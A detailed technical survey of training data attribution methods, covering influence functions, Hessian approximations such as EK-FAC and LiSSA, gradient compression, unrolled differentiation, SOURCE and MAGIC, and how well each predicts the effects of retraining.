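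The paper also measures the distance, because an upper bound doesn't show that real networks diverge this quickly. The experiments use BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Training of each model continued from a checkpoint with extra weight on 16 examples and the minibatches in the same order. The distance from the unmodified run grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

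The next experiment lowered the weight of one training example at a time and compared the resulting changes in test loss with scores computed at the starting checkpoint. It used 32 training examples and 16 test examples, giving 512 pairs, and repeated the comparison nine times with different selections of examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the start and kept falling.

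This decline occurs even when the minibatch order is fixed, so randomness between runs can't fully explain it. The paper concludes that researchers should test influence scores only over a limited number of further training steps, and recommends using them to correct errors through brief fine-tuning. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what a full retraining would do.

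### Attribution over many training runs

If small differences can make training reach a different solution, predicting the parameters of one retrained model may be unrealistic. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead want attribution to predict the distribution of outputs across training runs. They define an example's distributional influence as the difference between that distribution with the example in the training data and without it.

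This definition allows several measures of difference, including the change in the average output, the change in the output's variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice of measure can change which example appears most influential. In a regression with one input, removing the 30th training point moved the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing the 31st moved the average only modestly but made the predictions from different runs much more spread out, so it had the largest Wasserstein influence.

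Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this view to defend influence functions against poor leave-one-out results, arguing that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Averaging over enough runs reduces the noise, but it cannot remove the warm-start gap. If each toy run starts with a different random v, training without D leaves v at its starting value, so both the average output and its spread change, even though the influence estimate is zero in every run.

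The same paper shows that influence functions can arise without a unique minimum. It starts from unrolling, which differentiates the final parameters through every update of a particular training run. Under certain conditions, this derivative approaches the influence formula as training continues. The learning rates must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum grows without bound, and the run must settle at local minima. At these minima, any nonzero curvature must stay above some positive value, and the example's gradient must not point along a flat direction. The run must also approach the minima quickly enough, and both the parameters and the derivative must stay bounded.

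The influence formula in this result uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts the curvature only in directions where it isn't zero. The derivative can also have a component along the flat directions, where the curvature is zero, and that component depends on the history of the training run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the derivative to grow without limit if training approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction.

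These conditions help explain how the theorem can hold even though the correlations fade. The theorem describes training that settles down, and it requires the derivative to stay bounded, which rules out the uncontrolled growth that can happen earlier in training. In a small regression on concrete strength, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the correlation between unrolled and influence-function predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The predictions agreed better at smaller learning rates, and the flat directions contributed very little to them. Training that stops early or keeps a large learning rate may not reach this limit.

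A second theorem considers models drawn from a Boltzmann distribution, which makes parameters with lower loss more probable. As the distribution concentrates on the lowest-loss solutions, moving every model by its influence estimate becomes the best small adjustment for a slight change in an example's weight. This theorem also allows many equally good solutions, but it requires the example's loss to be the same at all of them.

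Both theorems concern small changes in weight, whose effects can differ sharply from those of full removal. If D has any positive weight, training eventually brings v to 1. The derivative of v with respect to D's weight is therefore zero at the end of training, as the influence formula predicts, but removing D completely leaves v at its starting value.

### Different rankings from a convex model

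Two correctly calculated effects can also disagree when the loss has only one minimum. An example is the logistic regression that Li and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST clothing images. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training images by how one gradient step on each image would change the query's loss. They then ranked the same images by the effect of slightly changing each image's weight and letting the model reach its new optimum.

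The average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.043. The effects had the same sign for 52% of the images, about what chance would give. The rankings from one gradient step and from five were very similar, with a correlation of 0.957.

The inverse Hessian can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). One training example has a gradient of (1, 0) and another has a gradient of (0, 0.2). For a single gradient step, their scores are proportional to 1 and 0.2. After dividing by the curvature, the scores become 0.1 and 2. The second example has a weaker immediate effect, but it changes a parameter that can move further without raising the loss on the rest of the data as much.

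Li and colleagues calculated the re-optimised effects with a damped inverse Hessian instead of refitting the model for every image. This approximation could account for some of the difference, but the two rankings also measure different changes to the model. A separate comparison in the same model suggests that the effects of small reweightings can be a good guide to the effects of removal. The ranking by exact removal correlated at 0.980 with the ranking after a very small increase in weight, and at 0.771 with the ranking after a much larger increase.

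They also compared one step with re-optimisation on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and the correlation was again close to zero, at 0.058.

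## How is curvature approximated in large networks, and does a better approximation help?

The influence formula multiplies gradients by the inverse of the Hessian, but for a large network that matrix is too large to store or invert in practice. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has 124 million rows and columns, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 61 petabytes, and inverting the matrix would take on the order of 10²⁴ multiplications. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would be about 4,000 times larger.

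But the formula only needs the product of the inverse with one vector. Let v be the query's gradient, G the Gauss–Newton matrix that usually replaces the Hessian, and λ the damping constant. The task is to find the vector x that satisfies

(G + λI)x = v,

where I is the identity matrix. The score of each training example is then the dot product of x with that example's gradient, divided by n. One x is enough for the whole training set.

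The size of the training gradients is a separate problem from approximating curvature. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) report in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that a single gradient takes up 162 MB for GPT-2 and 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. Searching millions of examples therefore requires either recomputing the gradients for each batch of queries or storing them in compressed form.

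### Iterative solvers

An iterative solver starts with a guess for x and improves it in steps. Each step needs the product of G with the current guess. A program can compute that product directly from the network, without building G, using about as much computation as two gradients.

Conjugate gradient solves (G + λI)x = v by minimizing the bowl-shaped function ½xᵀ(G + λI)x − xᵀv, whose slope is zero at the solution. It moves to the lowest point along one direction, then chooses the next direction so that the new move doesn't undo the earlier ones. This works well if each matrix-vector product uses the whole training set, which takes a lot of computation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method tends to perform poorly when the products are only estimated from minibatches.

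LiSSA, the solver Koh and Liang used for neural networks, works with minibatches. It repeats the update

x ← x − α(G̃ + λI)x + αv,

where G̃ is the curvature on a random minibatch and α is a step size. On average, x stops changing only when it solves the equation. In the toy data the curvature is 2 and the gradient of f(1) is 1, so the answer is 0.5. With α = 0.25 and no damping, x goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. LiSSA runs the whole procedure several times and averages the results to reduce the noise from the minibatches.

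The iteration can need many steps when curvature varies between directions, because the step size has to be small enough for the steepest one. In the model from the end of the previous section, the curvature is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for the other, and the query gradient is (1, 1). With α = 0.05, the first entry of x is within 1% of its final value after seven steps, but the second takes 919. After five steps, the two training examples are still in the wrong order, with scores of 0.097 and 0.050 instead of 0.1 and 2.

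Stopping after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, so running fewer steps adds more damping beyond what the user set. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps. Every new query needs its own run, which makes the method very slow for a large language model.

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces G with a simpler matrix that a computer can invert directly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously analysed with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters.

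The method relies on two facts. With cross-entropy loss, G equals the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient for a training input with a label drawn from the model's own predictions. And a linear layer's gradient is the outer product of its input a and its error signal δ. The procedure is:

1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring any curvature that links parameters in different layers.
2. Pass training inputs through the network, draw labels from its predictions, and record a and δ for each layer.
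3. Average aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and average δδᵀ to get a matrix S.
4. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, which are the directions along which each matrix only stretches a vector. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from A and one from S, defines a direction in the layer's parameter space.
5. Measure the mean squared gradient along each of these directions and use it as the curvature there.
6. To solve for x, express v in these directions, divide each entry by its curvature plus λ, and convert back.

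An older method, K-FAC, skips step 5 and multiplies the eigenvalues of A and S instead. That would be correct if the size of the input were unrelated to the size of the error signal. Suppose a layer has a single weight and two training inputs, one with a = 1 and δ = 3, the other with a = 3 and δ = 1. Both gradients are 3, so the curvature is 9. The averages of a² and δ² are both 5, so K-FAC gives 25, while EK-FAC averages the squared gradients directly and gives 9.

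One of GPT-2 small's layers has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, or 2.4 million weights. Storing its full block of G would take about 22 terabytes, whereas A and S together take 40 megabytes. However, more computation can't remove all of the approximation's error, because the method still leaves out links between layers, and step 5 corrects the curvature along each direction but not the directions themselves.

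Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and computed the inverse-Hessian-vector product orders of magnitude faster. They measured accuracy against the PBRF, not against retraining, and analyzed only the multilayer perceptron layers, not the attention layers. They processed dozens of queries together so that each training gradient had to be computed only once per batch of queries.

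### Compressing the gradients

TRAK first linearises the model: for small changes in the parameters, it treats the change in an output as roughly the gradient of that output times the change in the parameters. A classifier then behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are those gradients. To make this regression smaller before solving it, TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it to thousands of numbers. Vary and colleagues kept 20,480 numbers per image for CIFAR-10 and 2,048 per text for WikiText-2.

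Let φ(z) be the compressed gradient of the log-odds that the model gives to example z's correct label, and let Φ be the table of these gradients for all training examples. The TRAK score from one model is

φ(q)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z)(1 − p),

where p is the model's probability for z's correct label. A positive score means that z raises the log-odds of the query's correct label. The factor 1 − p makes the score small when the model already predicts z confidently, because such an example has little left to teach it. The matrix ΦᵀΦ plays the role of the curvature, and has only a few thousand rows.

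Random projection can also require too much memory. An ordinary random matrix that compresses the gradient of the GPT-2 layer above to 1,024 numbers would have 2.4 billion entries. LoGra instead compresses a and δ separately, to 32 numbers each, and multiplies the results to get a 32-by-32 table. Its two random matrices have only 123,000 entries in total. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that the full gradient never has to be held in memory, because backpropagation already produces it as a sum of products of a and δ.

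LoGra then estimates each layer's curvature by averaging the outer products of the compressed training gradients. This average, called the empirical Fisher matrix, is simpler than EK-FAC's estimate because it uses the real labels instead of labels drawn from the model. However, it depends on how badly the model fits each example. In the toy data, the squared gradients at w = 1.5 are 0.25, 4 and 6.25. Their average is 3.5, but the true curvature is 2.

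TrackStar also compresses each layer's gradient from both sides and uses an empirical Fisher matrix mixed from two sets of gradients. According to *Bergson*, it adds two rescaling steps, dividing each parameter's gradient by Adam's running average of its size and scaling each example's whole gradient to length one. The second step limits the effect of huge gradients, as the cosine does for TracIn, but the scores no longer estimate the size of an effect.

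*LoRIF* finds that the LDS rises substantially as the compressed gradients get larger, but the curvature matrix grows with the square of their size. Shrinking the GPT-2 layer's gradient only sixteenfold leaves 147,000 numbers per example and a curvature matrix of more than 80 GB for that layer alone. *LoRIF* therefore keeps only the directions of highest curvature and stores each example's table as the product of two short lists, so a 32-by-32 table takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. For 1,000 queries against 233,000 examples, these changes cut the scoring time from 211 seconds to 7. The paper applies the method to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

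The approximation that needs the least compute sets the curvature to the identity matrix, which gives the same dot product as TracInCP with a single checkpoint. Any damped influence function also approaches this dot product, apart from a constant factor, as λ becomes very large. On one machine with eight A100 processors, *Bergson* could compute dot products for a 72-billion-parameter model, but EK-FAC scores only for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

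### Covariances instead of an inverse

All these methods replace the Hessian with something easier to invert, whereas local Bayesian influence functions require no inversion. To compute them, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many sets of parameters near the trained ones and check whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. Lee and colleagues used this kind of measurement to track how influence changes during training.

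The samples come from a distribution that favours parameters with low training loss and close to the trained parameters θˢ. Its density is proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²),

where γ sets how strongly the distribution stays near θˢ. The sampler takes gradient steps on minibatches, with a pull back towards θˢ and some random noise added to each step. At intervals it records the loss on every training example and every query. The influence score is the covariance of the two losses over all the samples. Kreer and colleagues use the opposite sign, because they measure the effect of giving an example more weight.

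We can work this out exactly for the toy data. With γ = 0, the samples of w have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1/6, the inverse of the summed curvature. The covariance between C's loss and f(1) is −2.5/6 = −0.417, the same as the influence estimate for removing C. The two differ when the measurement is curved. For the loss on a query with a true value of 2, the covariance is 0.222 and the influence estimate 0.208. The difference comes from the curvature of the two losses and shrinks relative to the influence estimate as the data set grows. With a hundred times as much data, it would fall from 6.7% of the estimate to 0.07%.

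Kreer and colleagues prove that, in general, the leading term of the covariance is the classical influence function if the Hessian has an inverse. With the pull towards θˢ, the leading term is the damped influence function, and the damping λ = γ/n shrinks as the data set grows. If a neural network's Hessian has no inverse, the covariance still exists, but the undamped influence function is undefined. The score's meaning then depends partly on γ, and Kreer and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to choose it.

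This method works for any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers. It also computes the influence of every token on every other token at once. But each sample requires a pass over all the training examples and queries under study, so EK-FAC takes less compute when many queries can reuse its preparation. Sampling from a neural network's loss landscape is also hard, and a sampler that explores it badly gives biased scores. Kreer and colleagues report that their scores often predicted the results of retraining better than other influence estimates did.

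### Matched comparisons against retraining

An LDS is hard to interpret without the details of the experiment. For example, EK-FAC scores 0.464 and 0.257 in two tests that both use GPT-2 and WikiText. The table groups results that share a model, data set and training recipe, so only figures within a group are worth comparing.

| Model and data | Method | Models averaged | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2, batches of 8 | EK-FAC | 1 | 0.468 |
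| | EK-FAC | 10 | 0.464 |
| GPT-2, WikiText, batches of 64 | EK-FAC | 1 | 0.257 |
| | TrackStar | 1 | 0.184 |

In the first group, the figure for ten models comes from Vary and colleagues, and the figure for a single model comes from EleutherAI's *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*. Both retrained five times per subset, but they used separately trained sets of models. The second group comes from *Bergson*, which retrained 400 models and used 50 queries.

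TrackStar's lower score in the second group is clearly more than noise, since the 95% intervals extend only 0.015 either side. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a worse curvature estimate. *Bergson* compressed the gradients to 1,024 numbers per layer for TrackStar and left them uncompressed for EK-FAC, and TrackStar's rescaling could also affect its score.

Heo and colleagues offer better evidence on compression. They use EK-FAC and the training gradients to choose which directions to keep, whereas LoGra's basic version chooses them at random. They then store only the sign of each number and one scale per layer. On GPT-2 and WikiText-2, this method predicted the results of retraining better than LoGra and *LoRIF* did, with a sixteenth of the storage. They also tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but there they compared the compressed scores with uncompressed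 EK-FAC scores. Agreement between the two doesn't show that the compressed scores predict retraining well, because they could share EK-FAC's errors.

### How much does a better solver add?

Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, combines EK-FAC with an iterative solver. It starts from EK-FAC's estimate of x. At each step, it estimates the remaining error, v − (G + λI)x, from a minibatch, applies EK-FAC's approximate inverse to that error, and adds a fraction of the result to x.

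In the earlier example, one direction had a curvature of 0.1. If EK-FAC estimates that curvature as 0.2, then without damping it gives 5 for the entry of x, when the correct value is 10. The remaining error is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and dividing it by 0.2 gives a correction of 2.5. Full corrections bring the entry to 7.5, then 8.75, and to within 1% of the correct value after six steps, compared with 919 for LiSSA. Real minibatches are noisy, so ASTRA takes smaller steps, and Wang and colleagues ran it for 200 or 300 of them.

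ASTRA was tested in seven settings, from small regressions to GPT-2, each time by retraining on 100 random halves of the data with 10 to 100 runs per half. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping, so differences between their single-model scores come from the solver. ASTRA had the higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) in almost every setting. Its LDS with one model reached about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised this to 0.6.

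The largest improvement was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6. Some of that gain presumably comes from averaging. But for convolutional layers, EK-FAC also assumes that the derivatives at different positions in the image are unrelated, and ASTRA corrects for this. A better solver therefore probably helps most in networks where EK-FAC's assumptions fit worst.

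Wang and colleagues also tested which part of x matters by recomputing the scores on MNIST and FashionMNIST using only the directions in which the loss curves steeply. This lowered the LDS. The LDS also kept rising during the solver's later steps, after the steep directions had settled. These results explain why stopping LiSSA early is harmful, and they may explain why influence functions did worse than plain dot products in some earlier comparisons. Compression methods that discard the flatter directions may lower the LDS for the same reason.

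These gains are probably compatible with Bae and colleagues' finding that solver error was a tiny part of the disagreement with retraining. Bae and colleagues measured how far the model's outputs moved, whereas the LDS depends only on the order of the subsets. Finishing the training moves all the outputs by a similar amount, so it barely affects the order, but an error in x changes some examples' scores more than others and so can change the order.

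### Averaging over models

To average attribution scores, a researcher trains several models on the same data with different random seeds, computes each model's scores from its own gradients and curvature, and takes the mean. This is different from averaging the models' parameters and then computing the scores.

Averaging helps because part of each score depends on the seed. Let c be the variance of that part, measured across training subsets, divided by the variance of the part that all runs share. By the same reasoning as for noise in the retrained outputs, Vary and colleagues predict

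correlation with E models = limiting correlation / √(1 + c/E).

If c is 3, one model gives half of the limiting correlation and ten give 88%. If c is 0.1, one model already gives 95%, so adding more models helps little.

GPT-2 seems to be close to the second case. A single model scores 0.468, with an uncertainty of 0.015, which is indistinguishable from the 0.464 for ten models. The single model's seed was also one of the five used for retraining, which could have helped it slightly, but a large benefit from averaging would probably still be visible. The similar scores fit the low training noise that Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2.

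Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, such as the zero estimate for D in the toy model or the error from EK-FAC's assumptions about convolutional layers. This could be why Wang and colleagues found that averaging helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. Once a better solver has removed much of the shared error, more of the remaining error is noise, which averaging can reduce. On FashionMNIST, ASTRA's advantage over EK-FAC became much clearer after averaging.

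Averaging scores over ten models also changes what they estimate, from an example's effect on one model to its typical effect across models trained with the same procedure and data. If an example raises the query's margin by 0.2 in half of the runs and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, its average score is zero even though it matters in every run. The LDS averages over seeds too, so a higher LDS after averaging is good evidence that the scores better describe the typical effect, but no evidence that they better describe any particular model.

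The typical effect is the useful one for choosing data for the next training run, since nobody knows in advance how the next seed will turn out. Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a certain answer needs scores from that model. They could train a few more models to see whether the scores agree across seeds. If they do, the average is a reasonable guide to the deployed model too. If they don't, the disagreement may come from noise in the estimates or from real differences between the models, and the average can't distinguish between the two.

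## What is gained by differentiating through the whole training run?

Unrolling follows each update's effect through the rest of the training run by differentiating the final output through every later step. By contrast, TracIn measures each update's immediate effect, and influence functions use only the finished model. Unrolling also doesn't require training to have converged or the loss to have a single minimum.

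### Carrying an update forward

An update moves the parameters, so every later gradient comes from a different point. Suppose a second run skips example z at step t but otherwise keeps the same starting parameters and minibatches. Its parameters then differ from the original ones by

d = (ηₜ/b) ∇L(z, θₜ),

where b is the batch size. At the next step each run subtracts its own gradient, and the two gradients differ by about Hd, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's minibatch. The difference between the runs becomes

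d − ηHd = (I − ηH)d.

Every later step multiplies the difference by another factor of this kind. If z appears in several minibatches, its unrolled score is the sum of the results for all of them.

In the toy data, the factor for an update on an example is 1 − 0.1x², which is 0.6 for B and 0.9 for C. A's update adds 0.1 to w. The updates on B and C shrink this to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.054, which is exactly how much the output falls if the pass skips A.

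TracIn in effect sets all of these factors to 1. It also uses the query's gradient at each update instead of at the end of training, though this makes no difference when the measurement is f(1).

Influence functions leave out the history of the run. They use the final gradient and curvature for every step, as if training had spent unlimited time at the final parameters. With a single curvature h, the contributions of all those steps add up to

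η + η(1 − ηh) + η(1 − ηh)² + … = 1/h,

which is the inverse Hessian in the influence formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give conditions under which a real run approaches this limit, but a single pass is nowhere near it. The table compares the three estimates for the A, B, C pass, with the influence functions computed at its end.

| Example | TracIn | Influence function | Unrolling | Fall in f(1) when the pass skips it |
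|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.124 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| C | 0.354 | 0.531 | 0.354 | 0.354 |

Unrolling also captures the change in the direction of A's effect. After four passes at the same learning rate, TracIn still estimates that A raises the output by 0.057. Unrolling predicts that leaving A out of all four passes would raise the output by 0.019, and the true rise is 0.016. The prediction is slightly off because it extrapolates to zero weight from the slope at A's full weight, and the output is a curved function of that weight when A appears more than once.

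### Working backwards

Calculating these products separately for every training example would take far too much computation. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, avoid this by starting at the end of the run. Their method sets a vector u to the query's gradient at the final parameters, then does the following for each step t, from last to first:

1. For every example z in the minibatch, add (ηₜ/b) u · ∇L(z, θₜ) to its score.
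2. Replace u with u − ηₜHₜu.

For f(1) in the toy data, u starts at 1. The step for C shows that skipping C changes the output by −0.354, and it lowers u to 0.9. The step for B gives a change of −0.324 and lowers u to 0.54, and the step for A gives −0.054. One backward sweep therefore scores every training example for one query. As with iterative solvers, a program can compute Hₜu without building the Hessian. But the sweep needs the parameters from every step, which take a lot of storage for a large model.

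Hara and colleagues tested the method on sets of 200 training examples, rerunning training without each example while keeping everything else the same. They used census records, newsgroup posts and images of handwritten 1s and 7s. For logistic regression, the average Kendall correlation between the estimated and true effects was 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a network with two layers of eight units, the correlation was 0.75 on the census records and 0.45 on each of the other two sets, compared with 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for influence functions.

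This test favours unrolling, since it measures the quantity that unrolling estimates. But even with all the randomness fixed, the results for neural networks were far from perfect. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues could only prove an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

They also tried going back through only the last epoch (one full pass through the data), which takes much less storage. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the images that this version scored as harmful lowered the error rate about as much as using the full version. But when they retrained in the main experiment, they left those images out of only the last of 20 epochs, so the test couldn't show whether the shorter version misses effects from earlier in training.

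### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces SOURCE, which needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient, the average curvature and the learning rate as constant within each one. It also estimates an average over different minibatch orders, so it doesn't need a record of when each example appeared.

Let segment ℓ have K steps, learning rate η, average Hessian H and average gradient g on example z. Two quantities summarise it:

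S_ℓ = exp(−ηKH) and r_ℓ = (1/n)(I − S_ℓ)H⁻¹g.

Here r_ℓ is the change that removing z during the segment makes by the segment's end, and S_ℓ is the share of any earlier change that survives the segment. The exponential comes from multiplying K identical factors of I − ηH. With three segments, the estimated change in the final parameters is

r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁.

In the earlier model, the curvature is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for the other. If a segment has 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, then ηK = 10. For the steep parameter, (1 − S)/h is 0.1, the same as the inverse curvature. For the flatter one, it is 6.3 rather than the inverse curvature of 10, because the parameter hasn't had time to move that far. The second training example's score falls from 2 to 1.26. After another segment like this, almost none of the change in the steep parameter remains, but 37% of the change in the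 flatter one does.

With one segment, SOURCE is close to a damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK). This gives a reason for damping and a value for λ, which users of influence functions usually have to choose by hand.

SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate curvature. The experiments used six checkpoints in three segments, which required about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. With scores from a single model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TracIn and TRAK on the regression, image and text tasks. When scores were averaged over ten models, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. All the methods did much worse when the test removed only one training example.

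The paper also tests two cases that are hard for influence functions. In the first, training stopped after three epochs on data with many corrupted labels or targets. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In the second, the model trained on one dataset and then on another, and the methods estimated how the first dataset affected the final model. Influence functions have to pool the two datasets and assume the model fitted both. SOURCE can use S₂r₁ alone, the part of the first stage's effect that remains after the second, and it again did well against the other methods.

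### Exact metagradients

When SOURCE appeared, exact unrolling had been used only on models of up to about 300,000 parameters. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models with billions of parameters. A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as a learning rate. Ilyas and Engstrom built on this work with MAGIC, a method that computes the metagradient with respect to the weights of the training examples.

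Let sₜ be the state of training at step t. For plain gradient descent this is just the parameters, while for Adam it also includes the running averages. One update is sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, ω), where ω lists the examples' weights, and φ is the measurement on the final model. The backward recursion starts with Δ_T = ∇φ(s_T) and repeats two calculations, from the last step to the first:

βₜ = ∂[hₜ(sₜ, ω) · Δₜ₊₁]/∂ω

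Δₜ = ∂[hₜ(sₜ, ω) · Δₜ₊₁]/∂sₜ

Both treat Δₜ₊₁ as a constant. The metagradient is the sum of all the βₜ. For plain gradient descent, Δ is Hara and colleagues' vector u. The general form also includes an example's effect on later steps through Adam's running averages, which the Adam version of TracIn leaves out. A metagradient measures the effect of increasing an example's weight, so the predicted effect of removing the example has the opposite sign.

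The REPLAY algorithm supplies the states in reverse order without storing them all. It saves the state at a few points, then retrains from the nearest earlier saved point whenever the recursion needs a state in between. Repeating this on shorter and shorter stretches keeps storage and computation manageable. For a run of 1,000 steps divided into tenths at each level, REPLAY stores roughly 30 states at a time and takes about four times as much computation as training. *Bergson* adds a version that needs less recomputation but more storage. Both versions require deterministic training, because a repeated step has to reproduce the original state.

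Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing predicted and actual losses. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, so its predictions needed no rescaling.

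*Bergson* reproduced the result with a separate implementation. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE and 0.257 for EK-FAC.

### Predicting one model instead of an average

These tests fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have differed. The earlier methods are designed to predict average behaviour over many runs, and a correct prediction of the average is still scored as an error if the chosen run responds differently.

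The difference between 0.96 and 0.25 therefore combines two advantages of MAGIC, which calculates the derivative exactly and does so for the run under test. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributes, or how well MAGIC scores from one run would predict models trained with new seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate predictions over many seeds would give accurate predictions of the average, but every additional seed needs its own training run and metagradients.

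A developer who trained a model and can repeat the run exactly could use MAGIC to estimate how that model would have behaved without a certain document. Outsiders usually can't do this. *Bergson* notes that for models released with only their final parameters, such as Llama and Qwen, unrolling works only for fine-tuning that users do themselves.

MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the original data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom found an LDS near 1 for removals of 1% and clearly lower scores at 20%. How quickly it falls depends on the training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the LDS for another ResNet-9 fell from 0.91 at 1% to 0.78 at 5%, while a language model with 92 million parameters stayed above 0.99 at both. The language model was fine-tuned for only 256 steps at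 a low learning rate, which probably kept its response to removals close to linear.

### Training has to respond smoothly

An exact derivative is useful only if the output changes steadily as an example's weight goes from one to zero. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often give metagradients that are infinite or of little use.

Negative curvature is one likely cause, because it can make a small difference between two training runs grow very large. The derivative is still correct for a tiny change in a training example's weight, but a derivative this large poorly predicts the effect of removing the example entirely.

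Adam can also cause problems, because it divides by the square root of the average squared gradient. The slope of a square root grows without limit near zero, so a parameter with almost no gradient can produce a very large derivative. Adding a small constant inside the root limits the slope. *Bergson* uses 10⁻⁶ and describes the setting as sensitive.

Engstrom and colleagues measure smoothness by training three times: on the original data, on data with a small random change, and on data with twice that change. They then check whether each parameter moves in the same direction in the second half of the change as in the first. Their smoothness score is the average agreement, with more weight on parameters that move further, and ranges from −1 to 1.

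Wider layers and smaller final outputs made ResNet-9's training smoother. It also helped to apply batch normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer, before the activation function instead of after it. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

These changes have to happen before training, so MAGIC may not work on a model already trained in the usual way. As a simpler fix, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. But the scores then leave out everything the model learned in those first steps. Fine-tuning already starts from a pretrained model, which may be why it suits the method so well.

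### The cost per query

Each query needs its own backward sweep because the recursion starts from that query's gradient. In practice, one sweep takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on one A100, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But those two methods take about as long for many queries as for one, so MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

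A question about average performance counts as a single query. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC this way to score robot demonstrations by their effect on the trained robot's performance.

*Bergson* ran a similar experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. It fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, most of them related to that subject, and used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the top 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is good evidence that the top-scoring tokens mattered as a group, though it compares MAGIC only with random removal.

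### Sharing sweeps among queries

A forward sweep starts with a small change to the training examples' weights and tracks the resulting change in the parameters through training. The result works for any query, even one chosen afterward, but only for that one change in weights.

In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) changes the weights of all training examples at once in random directions and stores how the model's parameters respond. Combining many of these responses gives an estimate of how removing any small set of examples would change the model's output on any later query. The number of directions grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an error of 0.1 requires on the order of 100 sweeps and as many stored models, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

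Gunn also computes higher derivatives, so the method can follow a curved response instead of a straight line. The guarantee assumes these higher terms shrink quickly, and Gunn has checked this assumption only in small experiments with a minimal language model called microgpt.

Chen and colleagues combine backward and forward sweeps. If a backward sweep starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of their scores. In the toy model, one sweep is enough for every query. For example, the output at x = 3 is always three times f(1), so its scores are three times those for f(1). A neural network has many more parameters, but its queries still share some structure.

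The method runs a limited number of these combined sweeps, then approximates each query's list of scores by the closest weighted sum of the results. Finding that sum requires the dot product of each result with the query's unknown scores. One forward sweep per result computes these dot products for all the queries at once.

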